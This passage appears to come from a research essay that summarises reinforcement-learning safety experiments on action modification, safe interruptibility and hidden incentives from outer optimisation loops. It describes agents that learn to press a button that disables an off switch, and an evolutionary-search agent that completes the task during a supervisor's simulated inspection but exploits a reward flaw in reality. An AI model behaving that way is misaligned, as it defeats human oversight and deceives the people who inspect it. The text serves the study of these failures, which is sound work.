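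The result also depends on which action the designer records. If the learner updated the value of the *chosen* action, the failed moves would count as part of the environment's response to that choice. "Forward" would then be worth 9.5, and Q-learning would avoid the whisky too. This option is available only when the modification depends solely on the policy's choice in the current state.

### Off switches and overseers

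Ignoring the whisky's effect is a mistake, but ignoring a modification can be useful when it comes from a supervisor. In another of Langlois and Everitt's tests, a supervisor may permanently stop the agent on its way to the goal, unless the agent first makes a detour to press a button that disables the off switch. Sarsa and evolutionary search learned to press the button. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa did not, although individual Virtual Sarsa runs fluctuated during training, probably because of a fixed learning rate. Each method therefore behaved as a designer would want in one of the two tests and badly in the other.

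Orseau and Armstrong studied interruptions in 2016. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) explains that an agent is safely interruptible if it learns a policy that would be optimal if the interruptions stopped. Q-learning has this property as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Ordinary Sarsa lacks it because its learning target uses the agent's next action, which interruptions can change. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if that action is sampled from the uninterrupted policy instead.

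The exploration condition limits how reliably the supervisor can intervene. In one schedule that satisfies it, an attempted interruption at step t succeeds with probability 1 − c/log t, where c is a constant. With c = 1, about 7% of attempts would still fail after a million steps. El Mhamdi and colleagues note that these slow schedules guard against a supervisor who tries to interrupt at every step, and that faster ones may work in practice.

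The guarantee that interruptions won't affect what an agent learns does not carry over to several agents that learn separately. Suppose one self-driving car follows another, and the passenger in the front car sometimes brakes, but not when the rear car is too close. The rear car can then learn to follow closely so that the passenger never brakes. This can happen even if each car ignores interruptions to its own actions, because it still observes the effects of interruptions to the other car.

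#### Passing an inspection

Langlois and Everitt also built a task in which the supervisor inspects the policy itself. The agent first chooses whether to work in a simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time it ends up in the other one. It can then complete the task as intended or exploit a flaw in the reward. Completing the task as intended earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Before the agent acts in reality, the supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor forces the agent to abort, with a penalty of 3.

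All 100 runs of each method gave the same result. The average returns below follow from the rewards, without exploration.

| Method | Where it chooses to work | Action in simulation | Action in reality | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolutionary search | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |
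| Intended behaviour | Reality | Complete | Complete | 1.8 |

Sarsa accounts for the supervisor only when estimating what will follow an action. It values exploiting in reality at 3, because it updates that value only when the supervisor doesn't stop the agent. But the supervisor usually forces the agent to abort after it enters reality, so Sarsa values entering reality at about −3, and the agent goes to the simulation instead.

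Evolutionary search earned the highest return by behaving well only during the inspection, though it needed far more training data. Langlois and Everitt suggest that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may be preferable despite their low returns, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

Their convergence proofs assume that values are stored in a table and that the agent executes every action in every state infinitely often. An ε-greedy policy no longer guarantees the second condition once something else can change the agent's actions. Sarsa may also have no stable solution. Suppose action 1 ends the episode with a reward of 2, action 2 ends it with a reward of −2, and action 3 earns 1 and lets the agent choose again. If the supervisor replaces action 3 with action 2 whenever the policy is certain to choose action 3, then action 3 looks best until the policy always chooses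 it, and worse than action 1 afterwards.

Plain policy gradient behaved differently from the three value-based methods and evolutionary search. In a one-step task with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, the environment mostly executed actions that the policy gave a low probability. The value-based methods always chose the action worth 1 and earned −0.46 on average. Evolutionary search learned to favour the worst action and earned 0.55. Policy gradient split its choices between the two better actions and earned −0.54. Langlois and Everitt left this result for later work to explain.

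### When an outer loop rewards the long term

A designer can also hide part of the environment on purpose by setting the discount factor to 0, so that the learner maximises only its immediate reward. Such a learner should have no incentive to influence the situations it will face later. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that this safeguard can fail when another optimisation process runs on top of the learner.

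Their test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous action, which it cannot observe:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns ½ more than cooperating on the current step, so a learner with a discount factor of 0 should defect. But an agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, while one that always defects earns −½. A learner that cooperates in this test is therefore giving up immediate reward to improve its future situation, which the designer wanted to rule out.

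Policy gradient with a discount factor of 0 almost always learned to defect. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a method for tuning many learners in parallel. After a fixed number of steps, it does the following:

1. It ranks the learners by their latest reward.
2. It replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, including their policy parameters.
3. It randomly changes the learning rates.

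The inner algorithm still pushes every learner towards defection, but the outer loop copies established cooperators because they have higher rewards than established defectors. If one of five cooperators starts to defect, it earns ½ on that step and may replace another learner, but from the next step it earns −½ and falls behind the remaining cooperators.

Learners often cooperated when populations were large and copying was frequent. Krueger and colleagues plot how often this failure occurred in populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. An outer loop that used policy gradient to maximise total reward over several steps also produced cooperation, so the effect is not specific to population-based training.

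Q-learning could fail even without an outer loop. If each action were equally likely to follow cooperation or defection, the agent would value defecting at 0 and cooperating at −½. But its actions come in runs, so most defections follow a defection and earn −½, while most cooperative moves follow cooperation and earn 0. This can keep the two estimates almost equal. The agent mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, but this required a special starting condition, including one artificial memory of a defection that had earned −½. Without that condition, the agent always learned to defect.

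Moving each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step largely prevented the problem, because the benefit of cooperating then went to another learner. With this change, none of the Q-learning runs produced mostly cooperative behaviour. In population-based training, cooperation fell close to the baseline, except in small populations with very frequent copying between learners, where up to 20% of actions were still cooperative.

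The remedy did not work in a simulated news service, where recommending an article made users more interested in its topic and affected which kinds of user stayed. Adding population-based training to the recommender made its predictions more accurate, but also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. When recommenders with the same accuracy were compared, those with population-based training caused more change only above 60% accuracy. Because these feedback effects were built into the simulation, it shows that an outer loop such as population-based training can strengthen them, but not how strong they are on a real service.

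### From small tests to large models

These experiments show that the same reward can lead to different behaviour under different learning rules, and that adding an outer loop can change what a learner pursues. They do not show how often either effect occurs in large models. Langlois and Everitt used tables with one entry for each state and action, and Krueger and colleagues' largest network had a single hidden layer of 100 units. A large network shares parameters between situations, so it may not keep the value of an action separate from the circumstances in which a supervisor blocks it.

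The results for Q-learning are also weak evidence about language models trained with policy gradients, because plain policy gradient did not match any of the other methods in the one test that included it. Action modification can still occur in language-model training. Langlois and Everitt count the errors from compressing a policy as a form of it, and one example is the 8-bit sampling in Zheng and colleagues' experiments, where training collapsed without a correction. Those experiments tested whether training stayed stable, but they did not test whether the model learned to avoid or exploit the modification.
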